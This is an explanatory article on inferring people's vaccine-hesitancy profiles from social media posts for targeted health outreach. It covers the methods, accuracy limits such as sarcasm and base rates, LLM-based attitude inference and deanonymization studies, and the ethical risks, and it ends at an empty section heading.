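# Vaccination Outreach Based on Attitudes Inferred from Social Media: How It Would Work and Its Ethical Risks

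## Vaccine hesitancy and the proposal to reach people by inferred attitude

A 2011 working group of the World Health Organization (WHO) defined vaccine hesitancy as delaying or refusing vaccination although it is available. Health authorities usually respond to hesitancy with campaigns for the whole public or for large groups, such as parents or older adults. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, some researchers have proposed more individual outreach. Software would read people's public social media posts, infer their reasons for doubting or supporting vaccination, and group users with similar reasons into "hesitancy profiles". A health authority could then send people in each profile a message about their concerns. Most of the ethical dispute arises because these people have not asked for this attention and the software may misread them.

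### Degrees of hesitancy and reasons for it

Weinzierl and Harabagiu (2022), in *From Hesitancy Framings to Vaccine Hesitancy Profiles*, adopt the common view in the field that hesitant people form varied groups along a continuum between those who accept vaccines with no doubts and those who refuse them absolutely.

The reasons for hesitancy also vary. The WHO's 3C model groups them into confidence, complacency and convenience, and researchers have used it to classify posts, as in *Attitudes of Swedish Language Twitter Users Toward COVID-19 Vaccination*. A person who lacks confidence distrusts the vaccine or the institutions behind it. A complacent person thinks the disease is too mild or too unlikely to worry about. Convenience covers practical obstacles such as distance, cost and clinic hours. *Scaling up the discovery of hesitancy profiles* (Weinzierl, Hopfer and Harabagiu, 2023), a companion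 study on COVID-19 and human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines, reports that confidence explains the largest share of vaccine doubt.

Objections to mandates fit the model badly. Weinzierl and Harabagiu placed 86,306 (11%) of the Twitter users they profiled in a group they named "Mandate Debaters". These users mostly held that people should make their own informed decisions about COVID-19 vaccines, but they also overwhelmingly agreed that healthcare workers should be vaccinated and that refusing the vaccine endangers others. They objected largely to compulsion, although some also worried about particular vaccines, for example about blood clots with the AstraZeneca vaccine.

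Obstacles to vaccination also vary with social position. In Gavi's *Vaccine hesitancy can't be boiled down to a single factor* (June 2026), researchers report on their interviews with caregivers of young children in Brazil and South Africa. For lower-income families, the main obstacles were long waits, limited clinic hours, transport and occasional shortages. Some richer and better educated families talked more about side effects, distrust of drug companies and the right of parents to decide. The researchers use a newer definition of hesitancy, "a motivational state of being conflicted about, or opposed to, getting vaccinated". By that definition, a mother who wants the vaccine for her child but cannot reach the clinic is not hesitant. The distinction matters for outreach because a well-chosen message might ease a fear of side effects but will not remove practical obstacles such as limited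 clinic hours.

### Targeting, tailoring and two ways of learning an attitude

Tailoring means changing a message to suit its recipient, and targeting means choosing who receives it, though campaigners often use the two words interchangeably. Harukawa (2021), in an experimental study of political advertising, makes the same distinction and reserves "microtargeting" for targeting that relies on data about individuals. A health department that shows one advertisement only in districts with low vaccination rates is targeting without tailoring. A doctor who asks each patient about their worries and responds to them is only tailoring. Outreach by hesitancy profile would do both, since the profile would determine who hears from the authority and what they hear.

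Either practice requires some knowledge of what people think. A declared attitude is one that a person has stated in answer to a question. An inferred attitude is one that somebody else has worked out from the person's posts or behaviour without asking. The two Twitter studies show the difference because they grew out of a survey. In 2019 a team led by Rossen asked nearly 300 Australians, recruited through Facebook pages and parenting forums, 18 questions about vaccines and derived hesitancy profiles from their answers. Weinzierl and colleagues extended the same questions to the COVID-19 vaccine and searched Twitter for posts that seemed to answer them, which let them obtain profiles without "soliciting answers" from anyone.

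### The proposal in five steps

Put together, the outreach would run as follows.

1. Researchers or a health authority collect public posts about a vaccine.
2. Software infers a hesitancy profile for each author. It does so from the framings in the posts, meaning the claims or angles through which they present vaccination (such as "the vaccine was rushed"), and from the author's stance, which is whether the author accepts or rejects each framing.
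3. The authority puts a questionnaire to the people it has profiled and drops those whom the software placed wrongly.
4. Communicators write a message for each remaining profile.
5. The authority delivers the message, on the same platform or elsewhere.

Weinzierl and Harabagiu carried out the collection and the inference. They derived nine profiles covering 805,336 users from 9.1 million original tweets and 17.3 million retweets posted between December 2019 and July 2021. They did not send those users a questionnaire or any messages. Their paper covers the later steps in a few sentences about how public-health practitioners might use the system, and does not say who would send the questionnaire or through what channel. Weinzierl and colleagues add that the profiles show where on Twitter an intervention could reach people and which issues it would need to address.

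### The case for it

Proponents first argue that outreach based on inferred attitudes would be more relevant to the people it reaches. Weinzierl and Harabagiu expect it to become "much more personalized, directly addressing the themes, concerns, and moral priorities" of Twitter users. Research on groups gives this idea some support. MSUToday (2024) reports that a *BMJ* article by Argyris and co-authors lists ten insights from earlier research, including that messages seem to work best when they suit what an audience already knows and cares about. Surgo Ventures, a non-profit organisation that built its own audience groups from survey answers, similarly objects that studies comparing races or parties describe who is hesitant without explaining why. It calls that information "not actionable" for the officials who have to respond.

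A poorly chosen message can also do harm. *Vaccine campaign research* summarises message tests for a vaccination campaign in the US state of Illinois. Stressing the vaccine's effectiveness worked best, and worked especially well with women, Latino adults and people aged 35 to 49. Messages about the science behind the vaccine were the most likely to lower people's willingness to take it. The tests measured stated willingness in broad groups, so they make it plausible that the choice of message matters, but they do not show that software can choose the right message for a particular person.

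Much public effort goes into correcting false claims, but some people's worries have nothing to do with misinformation. Of the 113 framings that Weinzierl and Harabagiu identified, only 38 contained misinformation. Another 27 eroded trust in vaccines without making a false claim, for example by pointing out that nobody yet knew whether the vaccines would protect against future variants. Their "Demotivated" profile, with 89,827 users (11%), consists mainly of people who thought the vaccine offered too little benefit to justify its perceived risks. Someone in that position, or someone who objects to mandates, could reasonably take offence at a message explaining that vaccines contain no microchips. The *BMJ* article also found more evidence that anti-vaccine messages increase hesitancy than that efforts against misinformation reliably raise actual uptake.

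A campaign must also decide where to spend effort. By Weinzierl and Harabagiu's count, about 40% of the users they profiled already supported vaccination, in the profiles "Promoters", "Motivators" and "Motivated". A campaign has little to gain from trying to persuade them, and perhaps equally little from trying to persuade the 3% who believed in conspiracy theories. The researchers want interventions to reach the users "most likely to be convinced to vaccinate". They do not name a profile, but the most likely candidate is "Undecided", the largest of the nine, with 177,836 users (22%) who accepted misinformation about as often as they rejected it.

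The State of Illinois has already aimed a vaccination campaign at people with a particular attitude. It called them "the moveable middle", residents who want to protect their health but hesitate over vaccines. The data firm Civis Analytics estimated that about 46% of the population belonged to this group, based on a December 2020 survey of 2,067 adults. A survey of that size can show how large the group is and which demographic groups are over-represented in it, but not which of the millions of residents who weren't surveyed belong to it. Profiling people from their social media posts is meant to identify them.

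The last argument is about cost and speed. Rossen's team had answers from nearly 300 people, while Weinzierl and colleagues found 665,798 users who had expressed a view on confidence in the COVID-19 vaccines. Once such a system exists, each further user costs very little. *An analysis of COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy in the U.S.* (2024) presents a measure that combines machine learning with public data to track hesitancy faster than surveys do, though for counties rather than individuals.

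The saving is smaller than it appears from these numbers. Experts had to label 14,180 tweets by hand to train the 2022 system to recognise stance, and an authority that followed the full proposal would also have to survey the people it had profiled, which would bring back part of the expense that inference was supposed to avoid. Coverage is also incomplete. The 665,798 users were only 29% of the 2.3 million whose tweets about the COVID-19 vaccine the team had collected, and people who never tweet about vaccines are missing entirely.

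### The 2022 ethics statement

Weinzierl and Harabagiu discuss the ethics of their work in a two-paragraph statement near the end of the paper. They give the clearest short version of the proponents' position there and acknowledge some of the weak points. Sarcasm, jokes and untruthful posts may lead the system to assign people to profiles that do not fit them. Many users may also change their minds over time and delete or rebut their own tweets.

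In response to these worries, the two researchers call the downside of a mistaken profile "minimal" because they expect the system's users to be public-health practitioners developing interventions. They also expect questionnaires given before any intervention to filter out people with incorrect profiles.

Both defences are predictions about how people will behave. The first holds only if well-meaning professionals keep control of the system and do no harm to people they have misread. For the second to hold, an authority must send the questionnaire and people must answer it truthfully. The paper tests how well the software recognises stance and whether its profiles are coherent, but it doesn't test either defence.

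In the statement's second paragraph, the researchers report that the University of Texas at Dallas's institutional review board, which vets research on people, approved the collection of the tweets, all of which were public. They undertook to share only the tweets' identification numbers and their own labels, so anyone else who wants the text has to apply for access. They describe the quality of the labels as high, citing a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, but earlier in the paper they call the same score "moderate agreement". Cohen's kappa measures agreement between annotators, with 1 being perfect and 0 being what chance would produce. They believe that misjudged tweets are rare and so have little effect on the profiles.

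Weinzierl and Harabagiu do not ask whether users would agree to have their views on vaccines profiled, or whether an authority ought to tell them about the profiling. They also do not consider who else might want a list of undecided people, even though they observe elsewhere in the paper that people who spread vaccine misinformation mainly target the undecided.

### Who has tried it

No health authority is known to have run all five steps. Microtargeting for public health was "still in its early stages" in late 2022, according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* (Gaysynsky, Heley and Chou, 2022), a review from the US National Cancer Institute. The examples in the review select people by age, sex, location or search terms. In one, doctors recorded short videos about COVID-19 vaccines, which the campaign showed on Facebook in the US zip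 codes with the highest death rates and mostly Black or Latino residents. The videos reached nearly 10 million people. This is demographic advertising, which doesn't require guessing what any one viewer believes. The same is true of the advertisements described in the *Washington Post* article *Telling conservatives it's a shot to 'restore our freedoms'* (Merrill and Harwell, 2021). Appeals to freedom and to trust in the military had some success with college-educated conservatives, according to a summary of the *Post*'s reporting in WARC's *The strategies deployed against vaccine hesitancy*.

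During the pandemic, governments used statistical models to estimate vaccine hesitancy by place. US federal officials used survey data to estimate hesitancy rates for states, counties and smaller areas, and published them to support local outreach (CDC's *Vaccine Hesitancy for COVID-19*, 2021). StateScoop's *Civis Analytics releases digital toolkit to reach vaccine skeptics* describes a toolkit the company sold to agencies, which included a searchable map of the most hesitant communities. In Missouri, consultants used machine learning to sort census tracts (small statistical districts) into ten segments, according to JPHMP Direct's *Tailoring Outreach Strategies for COVID-19 Vaccination*. They then hypothesised the main barriers in each segment and recommended outreach to match. The conclusions about motives were guesses based on an area's education, income and similar traits, and they applied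 to the district as a whole.

One project in the same state did begin with social media. Before a county-funded vaccination campaign on the east side of Kansas City, researchers analysed tweets from American cities to learn what residents were worried about. *A case study of using natural language processing to extract consumer insights* reports the results. The campaign concentrated on six zip codes with low vaccination rates. This was social listening, in which health authorities, or others working for them, monitor public online discussion. Social listening usually yields findings about groups. Here the findings informed the campaign's messages but did not provide a list of people to contact.

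Private insurers have come closest to scoring individuals for health outreach. In 2021 the American insurer Humana asked more than 750 master's students to build a model to predict vaccine hesitance, so that it could design targeted outreach for vulnerable groups. Mays Business School (2021), which ran the contest with Humana, quotes a company executive who said the insurer was using predictive modelling to reach its "most at-risk and hesitant member populations". The school does not report whether Humana used the winning models. Medorion's *Optimizing COVID-19 vaccination motivation*, a technology company's sales pitch to health plans, describes a similar service, with different messages for individual members according to their clinical, vaccination and demographic data. The pitch is better evidence of what was offered than of what anyone did. In both cases the insurer would contact its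 own members, and neither description mentions social media posts.

An older study came closer in its use of social media. In 2016 researchers recruited young gay and bisexual men for an HPV vaccination programme through Facebook advertisements, targeted using key terms from users' timelines and "liked" pages. The researchers inferred who belonged to this group but did not select men by their views on vaccines. Gaysynsky and colleagues note that the same recruitment was no longer possible because Facebook announced in 2021 that it would remove targeting options of this kind.

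Political campaigns routinely score the attitudes of named individuals. *Why am I seeing that political ad* (2022) reports that HaystaqDNA, a firm that worked on Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, advertised dozens of voter scores, including some on COVID-19. In the most fully documented example, the organisation Murmuration asked 8,002 registered voters in December 2025 whether vaccines are safe and effective, then trained a model on their answers together with demographic, commercial and voting records. The model gives voters across the country a score from 0 to 100, the estimated probability that they would agree that vaccines are safe and effective. Murmuration intends the scores to help election and policy campaigns turn out high scorers for pro-vaccine candidates and persuade people with middling scores.

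Murmuration's score is much better at identifying people who support vaccines than people who don't. In a test on 1,543 respondents whose data had not been used to train the model, 90% of the top-scoring fifth supported vaccines, compared with roughly 64% of voters on average. The lowest-scoring tenth of voters have scores between 22 and 44, so by the model's estimate a substantial minority of even this group are supporters. A middling score may belong to a voter who is undecided about vaccines, or to one with firm views whom the available records describe badly. A campaign that writes to both as if they were undecided will misjudge the second.

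## How a system turns posts into a hesitancy profile

Weinzierl and Harabagiu published their profiling system in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. Researchers would now build most of its parts with large language models. The system is still worth following step by step because its designers documented each stage between a person's tweets and the profile assigned to that person.

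### From survey questions to framings

The two researchers collected 9,133,471 original English-language tweets and 17,346,664 retweets that contained "vaccine" together with "covid" or "coronavirus". Removing near-copies left 5,865,046 original tweets.

To find out what people were claiming about the vaccines, the researchers then used each of the 18 questions from the survey by Rossen's team as a search query. Language experts examined the 300 top-ranked tweets and judged fewer than 60% of them relevant. They sorted the relevant tweets by whether the author accepted, rejected or doubted the idea in the question, and condensed each group of like-minded tweets into a short summary, called a framing. This produced 113 framings, such as "Governments hide vaccine safety information".

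The choice of questions limits what the system can find. The 18 questions cover five subjects: vaccine safety, effectiveness, necessity, freedom to choose, and conspiracy theories. None concerns distance, cost or clinic hours. A person who wants the vaccine but cannot get to a clinic may well say so on Twitter, but the system has no framing that matches the complaint.

In a second round of searching, the researchers used each framing as a query against the whole collection, including retweets. For each framing, they kept up to 400,000 tweets that scored above a relevance threshold. This left 19,233,144 tweets that might express one of the framings.

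### Themes and moral values

The researchers next sorted the framings into categories, and a framing could belong to more than one. Thirty-eight contained misinformation, 27 eroded trust without it, 25 built trust in vaccines, 32 dealt with civil rights, and 28 showed either knowledge of vaccines or a lack of it. They divided these categories into 27 themes: nine for misinformation, seven each for building and eroding trust, and two each for civil rights and vaccine literacy.

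Some themes are broad. The misinformation theme "Unsafe Vaccine" includes the framings that the vaccine is a bioweapon, makes people "5G compatible" and makes pregnancies risky. Because the later steps use themes rather than individual framings, a pregnant woman worried about her baby and a man who believes the vaccine is a bioweapon can receive the same score on this theme, even though a doctor would be unlikely to say the same thing to both.

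A computational linguist and a public-health expert also tagged each framing with the moral values it implies. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which comes from social psychology and describes morality through five pairs of opposites: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. They tagged the framing about governments hiding safety information with harm, betrayal and authority. Harm was the most common tag, with 45 framings, followed by subversion with 44. The tags helped the software to recognise stance and the researchers to describe the finished profiles in moral terms. The promise to address people's "moral priorities" comes from these descriptions.

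### Labelling each author's stance

The system recognises the stance of a tweet's author using COVID-Twitter-BERT-v2, a small language model trained on 97 million tweets about COVID-19. It processes a framing and a tweet together, adding the framing's moral tags and information about the words' grammatical links, emotional associations and similarity in meaning. It then calculates three probabilities: that the author accepts the framing, that the author rejects it, and that the tweet takes no stance or concerns something else. The system discards tweets in the last group.

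Experts labelled examples by hand to train and test the system, marking 7,269 acceptances but only 2,327 rejections. The system therefore had fewer rejections to learn from, and Weinzierl and Harabagiu report that it recognises them less well. This matters because people often express support for vaccines by rejecting something.

The system found a stance in 1,741,269 tweets by 805,336 users, an average of about two each. Heavy users usually write a large share of all posts, so many of the others probably had only one tweet with a stance. Some may not have written that tweet themselves, because retweets also counted.

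Two posts may still be enough to tell whether someone supports or opposes vaccination, but they can cover only a few of the 27 themes in a hesitancy profile, which is supposed to capture a person's reasons. *Vaccine Hesitancy on Social Media*, an analysis of 1.5 million vaccine tweets from 2011 to 2019, found that 91.83% of users with at least two tweets were consistent in their position, but it classified tweets only as positive, negative or neutral.

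### From stances to nine profiles

The system turns each user into a vector, a list of 27 numbers with one number per theme. Every accepted framing counts as +1 and every rejected one as −1, and the score for a theme is the average:

score for a theme = (acceptances − rejections) / (acceptances + rejections)

Someone who accepts three framings within a theme and rejects one scores (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. The meaning of a score depends on the theme. A +1 suggests that the person believes false claims if the theme is misinformation, but supports vaccination if the theme is trust-building.

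The average does not show how many tweets it is based on, so one tweet produces the same +1 as fifty tweets that all agree. A theme that a user has never mentioned is left empty and counted as zero, which is also the score of an ambivalent user who has accepted and rejected framings equally often.

The researchers then grouped similar vectors with k-means clustering, a standard method. It places a chosen number of centres among the users, assigns each user to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its users, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers tried every number of groups from two to twelve and chose nine, which gave the smallest average distance between users and their centres. They then read the tweets of the 50 users nearest to each centre to see what each group had in common, and named the profiles accordingly.

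| Profile | Users | Share | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 177,836 | 22% | Accept misinformation nearly as often as they reject it |
| Promoters | 135,933 | 17% | Present vaccination as good for public health and rebut myths |
| Motivators | 131,717 | 16% | Urge other people to get vaccinated |
| Demotivated | 89,827 | 11% | See too little benefit to justify the perceived risks |
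| Mandate Debaters | 86,306 | 11% | Argue about compulsion and personal choice |
| Concerned | 67,845 | 8% | Follow the science but have particular worries, such as blood clots |
| Motivated | 51,144 | 6% | Tell stories of getting vaccinated with only minor side effects |
| Misinformers | 37,906 | 5% | Spread misinformation aggressively |
| Conspirators | 26,822 | 3% | Accept only conspiracy theories, such as that the vaccine changes DNA |

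A group's name best fits the people near its centre. Somebody at the edge gets the same name, although nobody has read that person's tweets.

The "Undecided" profile needs particular care because outreach would most likely target it. Its members split about 50/50 on whether the vaccine is an unsafe poison, and 60/40 on whether the government provides accurate safety information. Weinzierl and Harabagiu interpret this as people picking and choosing among framings. With so few tweets per person, part of the split could also come from different people who each hold a firm view. The group may include some people who are torn, some who are certain, and some whose tweets fitted no other profile.

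The same researchers obtained quite different profiles from much the same material. The Communication Initiative's *Scaling Up the Discovery of Hesitancy Profiles* summarises their companion study, which used the same 5.9 million original tweets and 113 framings. Its largest COVID-19 profile was "Ambivalent", with 48% of users, followed by "Debunkers" with 35%, "Promoters" with 9% and "Skeptics" with 7%. In the other analysis, 22% of users were undecided and 17% were "Promoters". Such profiles can still be useful, but they depend on how the analyst represents and groups people, so a health authority that used the companion study's profiles would contact a different set of users.

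### How one sarcastic post can move a person

A single misread post can distort a profile. Suppose a woman who supports vaccination has tweeted about it twice. In the first tweet, she writes that she got her jab to protect a neighbour who cannot have one. The system correctly records that she accepts a framing in the theme about the role of vaccines in public health, and gives her +1 for that theme. In the second, she writes: "Second dose done. My 5G has never been faster!"

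She is mocking the claim that the vaccine makes people 5G compatible, so her score on "Unsafe Vaccine" should be −1. If the system labels the joke as acceptance, the score becomes +1. Her other 25 themes are empty, and her vector changes as follows.

| | Unsafe Vaccine (misinformation) | Role of vaccines in public health (trust) | Other 25 themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | −1 | +1 | empty |
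| Joke taken literally | +1 | +1 | empty |

Misreading the joke moves her a distance of 2, almost twice the average distance between a user and the centre of the user's profile (1.05). Her correct vector resembles those of the Promoters, who accept trust-building framings and reject misinformation. The error makes her appear to accept both, which looks more like the Undecided. Her assigned profile would depend on the positions of the centres, but if it were the Undecided, a health authority might write to reassure her about a conspiracy theory she had been mocking.

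More posts would reduce the error, because one misread stance among *n* in the same theme shifts the score by 2/*n*. If she had also rejected nine such framings in plain words, her score would be −0.8 instead of −1, and her profile would probably not change. If the joke were her only tweet, her vector would be the exact opposite of the correct one. People who post rarely are therefore the most exposed to such mistakes, and most people in the data probably do post rarely, since they average two tweets each.

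Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Double vaccinated, 5G boosted!*, quote a tweet that makes this kind of joke: "I wouldn't do it for their vaccine, I'm waiting for the 6G". They take it as support for vaccination from someone ridiculing the idea that injections contain chips. A reader who knows nothing else about the tweet's author could easily be unsure how to interpret it, so the researchers looked for evidence beyond the tweet.

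### Using friends' posts to infer a stance

Chen and colleagues' method uses recent posts by a user and the user's contacts. The researchers collected tweets about vaccines by 69,936 active users in Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg, and mapped who followed whom. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) released an earlier version of the paper under the same title.

To label a tweet, the system first converts its text into numbers with a multilingual language model. It does the same for the author's last three vaccine tweets and for the last three by everyone within two steps in the network, meaning the author's followers, the people the author follows, and the contacts of both. A neural network designed for network data learns how much weight to give each contact. The system then combines the resulting summary of the other tweets with the tweet itself and chooses one of four labels: positive,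 negative, neutral, or positive about vaccination but dissatisfied with how the government is managing it. The fourth label was necessary because many supporters of vaccination sounded angry, including one who called it criminal to shut down a vaccination site and let doses go to waste.

The additional posts raised accuracy from 0.65 to 0.80 on the researchers' test tweets. People who oppose vaccination often have contacts who support it, so the researchers chose a type of network that can handle disagreement between contacts.

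The method improves accuracy, and it should help most with the sarcastic posts that mislead a system limited to the text, but it gives people's own words less weight when it infers their attitudes. Users in this network had 127 connections on average, so two steps can take in a very large number of people. A person's label may therefore depend on tweets by strangers, which that person has never seen and cannot correct. Someone who writes one ambiguous sentence could receive a different label after a friend of a friend posts something new.

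The same researchers also tried to forecast changes in attitude. They measured a user's hesitancy as the number of negative tweets minus the number of positive ones, divided by their total. Then they counted the popular tweets on each of 11 themes, such as bad news about vaccines or distrust of drug companies, that had reached each user. Using only these counts, their best model predicted with an accuracy of 0.76 whether a user's hesitancy would rise, fall or stay the same. In principle, a health authority could use such a forecast to reach people before they became hesitant, with messages about doubts they had not yet expressed.

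### Predicting who will turn against vaccines

*Detecting Anti-Vaccine Users on Twitter* (Schmitz, Muric and Burghardt, 2021) introduced AVAXTAR, a free software package. Given a username, it downloads the account's recent tweets and calculates the probability that the account will spread anti-vaccine content in future.

The training data came from about 130,000 accounts. Around 70,000 had used a hashtag or keyword associated with the anti-vaccine movement. The other 60,000 had not, and about half of these belonged to people who retweeted doctors and epidemiologists. For each anti-vaccine account, the researchers trained the software only on tweets from the 15 months before the account first used one of these terms, so the software had to find early signs in other language. It performed best on tweets from just before that first use, but it still did much better than chance on tweets a year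 older.

The software predicts that an account will use a term from a list, which doesn't necessarily mean that the user has changed their mind about vaccines. Some users may have opposed vaccines for years without using any of the listed hashtags. Others may have used one ironically, as Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge.

The early signs may not concern vaccines. When the researchers compared the two groups' vocabulary, they found that the anti-vaccine accounts mostly talked about politics, with words such as "Trump", "Biden", "fraud" and "patriot" standing out. A system trained on such accounts could give a high score to somebody who has never mentioned vaccines but writes like people who oppose them. Weinzierl and Harabagiu's system has weaknesses, but it does require a tweet about the COVID-19 vaccine.

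Schmitz and colleagues expect policy-makers to use the predictions to target campaigns better. They decline to judge whether a score of 0.6, or even 0.99, makes someone anti-vaccine. But they also recommend 0.5729 as the best cut-off between the two classes, which puts a person with a score of 0.6 in the anti-vaccine class.

### What large language models have changed

Even before the current generation of language models, running a finished classifier took little computing power. Chen and colleagues' system could process more than 3.5 million tweets a day on a single server. Most of the effort went into building the classifier. Chen and colleagues hired ten students to label 18,246 tweets and had every label checked twice, and Weinzierl and Harabagiu needed experts at two universities and a neural network designed for the task.

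Much of that work is now optional. *The Shifting Landscape of Vaccine Discourse* (2025) used a written instruction to have Llama 3.3, a freely available model from Meta, label the vaccine stance of posts from 2013 to 2022. The study needed hand-labelled posts only to check the results, and 500 were enough. The model matched the human label about two-thirds of the time, so the study relied on it for monthly trends and not for individual posts. *MoPrO-SD* (2026), which tests a way of improving such instructions, includes a set of vaccine posts with 500 training examples, compared with 10,250 for the 2022 system.

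Plain-language instructions can also cover cases that once required special engineering. In *The Structure and Dynamics of the Online MAHA-sphere* (2026), a study of online discussion around the "Make America Healthy Again" movement, researchers had an open model label people's stances on 12 health themes, including vaccines. They instructed it to treat a question as neutral unless it implied a view, and to label people by their own underlying stance when they described an opponent's opinion. Anyone who can write clearly can write such rules, although the model may sometimes misapply them.

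Language models can also infer attitudes from posts about other subjects. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two models, neither specially trained for the task, whether people posting on Debate.org and Reddit were Republicans or Democrats. For each text, the model gave an answer and a confidence score from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined the most confident answers for each user. With Reddit posts on non-political topics, GPT-4o scored 0.61 on single texts and 0.80 when answers were combined by user, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Posts about religion, science and health revealed more about political alignment than posts about sport or music.

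This result depends partly on the choice of users. The Reddit group consisted of people whose comments were popular in strongly partisan forums, and less committed people would presumably be harder to classify. But pooling many posts should also help in classifying attitudes to vaccines. It would help with cases like the sarcasm example, because a joke is easier to recognize when compared with a hundred other posts than with one. Pooling would also require collecting far more of what each person has written, most of it unrelated to vaccination.

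A model that can browse the web can infer people's traits without anyone collecting their posts first. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave two OpenAI models only the usernames of 1,384 people on X, formerly Twitter, who had stated their age, gender, social class and politics in a survey. The models were right more than half the time on every trait, except that one of them did worse on politics. In a separate test with invented accounts, the models also gave answers when an account had been suspended and only a name and a picture were visible. A health department that received only the resulting label could not tell whether it was based on years of posts or on a picture.

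In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report the cost of a more intrusive task, identifying the people behind anonymous accounts. Their AI agents worked from a summary of each account's posts, at a cost of between $1 and $4 per account, and correctly identified two-thirds of 338 users of the forum Hacker News. All 338 had originally linked their accounts to their real names, which made them easier to find than most users. Lermen and colleagues argue that a skilled investigator could have noticed the same clues, and that the change is in the cost. The same is broadly true of inferring attitudes. A nurse could always have spent an afternoon reading a stranger's tweets and formed a view of why that person distrusted vaccines, but no health department could have paid nurses to do this for 805,336 people.

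Models may perform worse on ordinary posts than they do in tests. According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a review of the privacy risks, many tests use clean text chosen because it contains personal information, whereas ordinary posts are noisy and often reveal nothing relevant. More context does not always help. In *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) added up to ten of a user's other tweets to the prompt. This improved the results for tweets about COVID-19 measures but worsened them for tweets about company mergers, because the models had trouble separating useful information from irrelevant context. However, most of these experiments used models from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

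The data have become harder to get. Beck and colleagues lost their academic access to Twitter mid-project. They also could no longer retrieve full information for about 80% of the tweets in three older collections, because users had deleted the tweets or the accounts had become private or suspended. A team repeating the 2022 study today would need much less expertise to infer the profiles, but might struggle to obtain 26 million tweets.

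None of these newer projects sorts people into hesitancy profiles, but an analyst could easily do so with a language model. The analyst would give it someone's posts and descriptions of the nine profiles, then ask which profile fits best. That single request would replace the framings, the vectors and the clustering, but it would also make profiles harder to check. In the 2022 system, an official who doubted a profile could trace it back from the vector to the theme, and from there to the tweet that the software had misread. An official could ask a language model for its reasons, but its explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the answer.

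## How often the profile is wrong about the person

A hesitancy profile can be wrong because the software misreads a post, or because the post is a poor guide to what its author thinks. In most tests, researchers check only for misreading, by labeling some posts by hand and counting how often the software's labels match theirs. Checking whether a profile fits the person requires asking that person, and few studies have done that.

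### Precision, recall and base rates

Two numbers describe how well a system applies a label such as "undecided". Precision is the share of people given the label who truly fit it. Recall is the share of people who truly fit the label whom the system finds. A system that calls everyone undecided has perfect recall and poor precision. If it picks out a single undecided person and nobody else, it has perfect precision and almost no recall. Researchers often combine the two numbers in an F1 score, which is low if either of them is low:

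F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common the label is among the people examined. Suppose that 10% of 100,000 users are undecided, and that a system finds 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

| | Flagged as undecided | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Not undecided | 9,000 | 81,000 | 90,000 |
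| Total | 16,000 | 84,000 | 100,000 |

The precision is 7,000 / 16,000, or 44%. The system handles 90% of the other users correctly, yet more than half of the people it flags are not undecided, because there are nine times as many people to flag by mistake as there are to find. With *b* for the base rate and *f* for the share of other users wrongly flagged, the general formula is:

precision = (recall × *b*) / (recall × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

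If 22% of users were undecided, the share that Weinzierl and Harabagiu report, the same system would have a precision of 66%. If 5% were undecided, its precision would be 27%. To reach 90% precision at the original base rate of 10%, the system would have to wrongly flag less than 1% of the other users, instead of 10%, while still finding as many of the undecided.

Poor recall can make the flag useless. If the system found only 10% of the undecided, it would flag 1,000 of them along with the 9,000 people who are not undecided. One in ten flagged people would be undecided, so a health authority could do as well by picking names at random.

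### Tests of the 2022 system

Weinzierl and Harabagiu tested their stance recognition on 2,815 pairs of a tweet and a framing, which experts had labelled by hand.

| Author's stance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the framing | 77.8% | 90.5% | 83.6 |
| Rejects the framing | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.8 |

The average of the two F1 scores, called the macro F1, is 75.2. The same language model scored 69.1 without the added information about grammar, emotion and moral values. Even with that information, the final system missed about a third of the rejections, and about a third of the rejections it reported were wrong.

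Together, these figures imply that about 76% of the stances the system reported in the test were correct. Users had an average of two tweets with a reported stance. If errors were independent, the system would read both tweets correctly for about 58% of users with two. Not every error would change the user's profile.

The system may do worse outside the test. About two-thirds of the test pairs contained a stance, but in the full collection the system found one in only 9% of the 19.2 million tweets its search retrieved. This is the base-rate problem again, since a larger share of irrelevant tweets creates more opportunities to detect a stance where there is none. Weinzierl and Harabagiu do not report precision for the full collection.

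The experts' labels are uncertain too. Their Cohen's kappa of 0.67 comes from a sample of 1,000 tweets that at least two experts had judged. Kappa is calculated as

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two experts would agree on half of the tweets by chance, a kappa of 0.67 means that they agreed on about 84% and disagreed on roughly one in six. Some of the software's apparent errors are therefore on tweets that experts also disagreed about. The software may also have been scored as correct on some tweets because it matched the reading of an expert who was wrong about the author.

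The researchers also checked the finished profiles by taking the 50 users nearest the centre of each one and drawing 360 pairs from them, half with the same profile and half with different ones. Language experts read each pair's tweets and judged whether the two users belonged together. Precision was 0.815 and recall was 0.880, where random grouping would give 0.5 for both. These figures imply that the experts recognised about 158 of the 180 pairs with a shared profile and separated about 144 of the 180 others.

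This is good evidence that the profiles are better than random, but weak evidence of how accurate they are for typical users. The check drew on at most 450 of the 805,336 people profiled, all of them the clearest examples of each profile. It left out people near the boundary between two profiles, who are the most likely to have the wrong one. Even for the clearest examples, the experts grouped together one in five of the pairs that the software had separated.

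The check also tested only whether users with the same profile post similar things. Nobody asked the users what they believed, so the check could not show whether the profile describes them correctly. Two users who post claims both for and against vaccines will look alike to a reader, even if one is torn and the other enjoys arguing.

### Comparing tweets with their authors' survey answers

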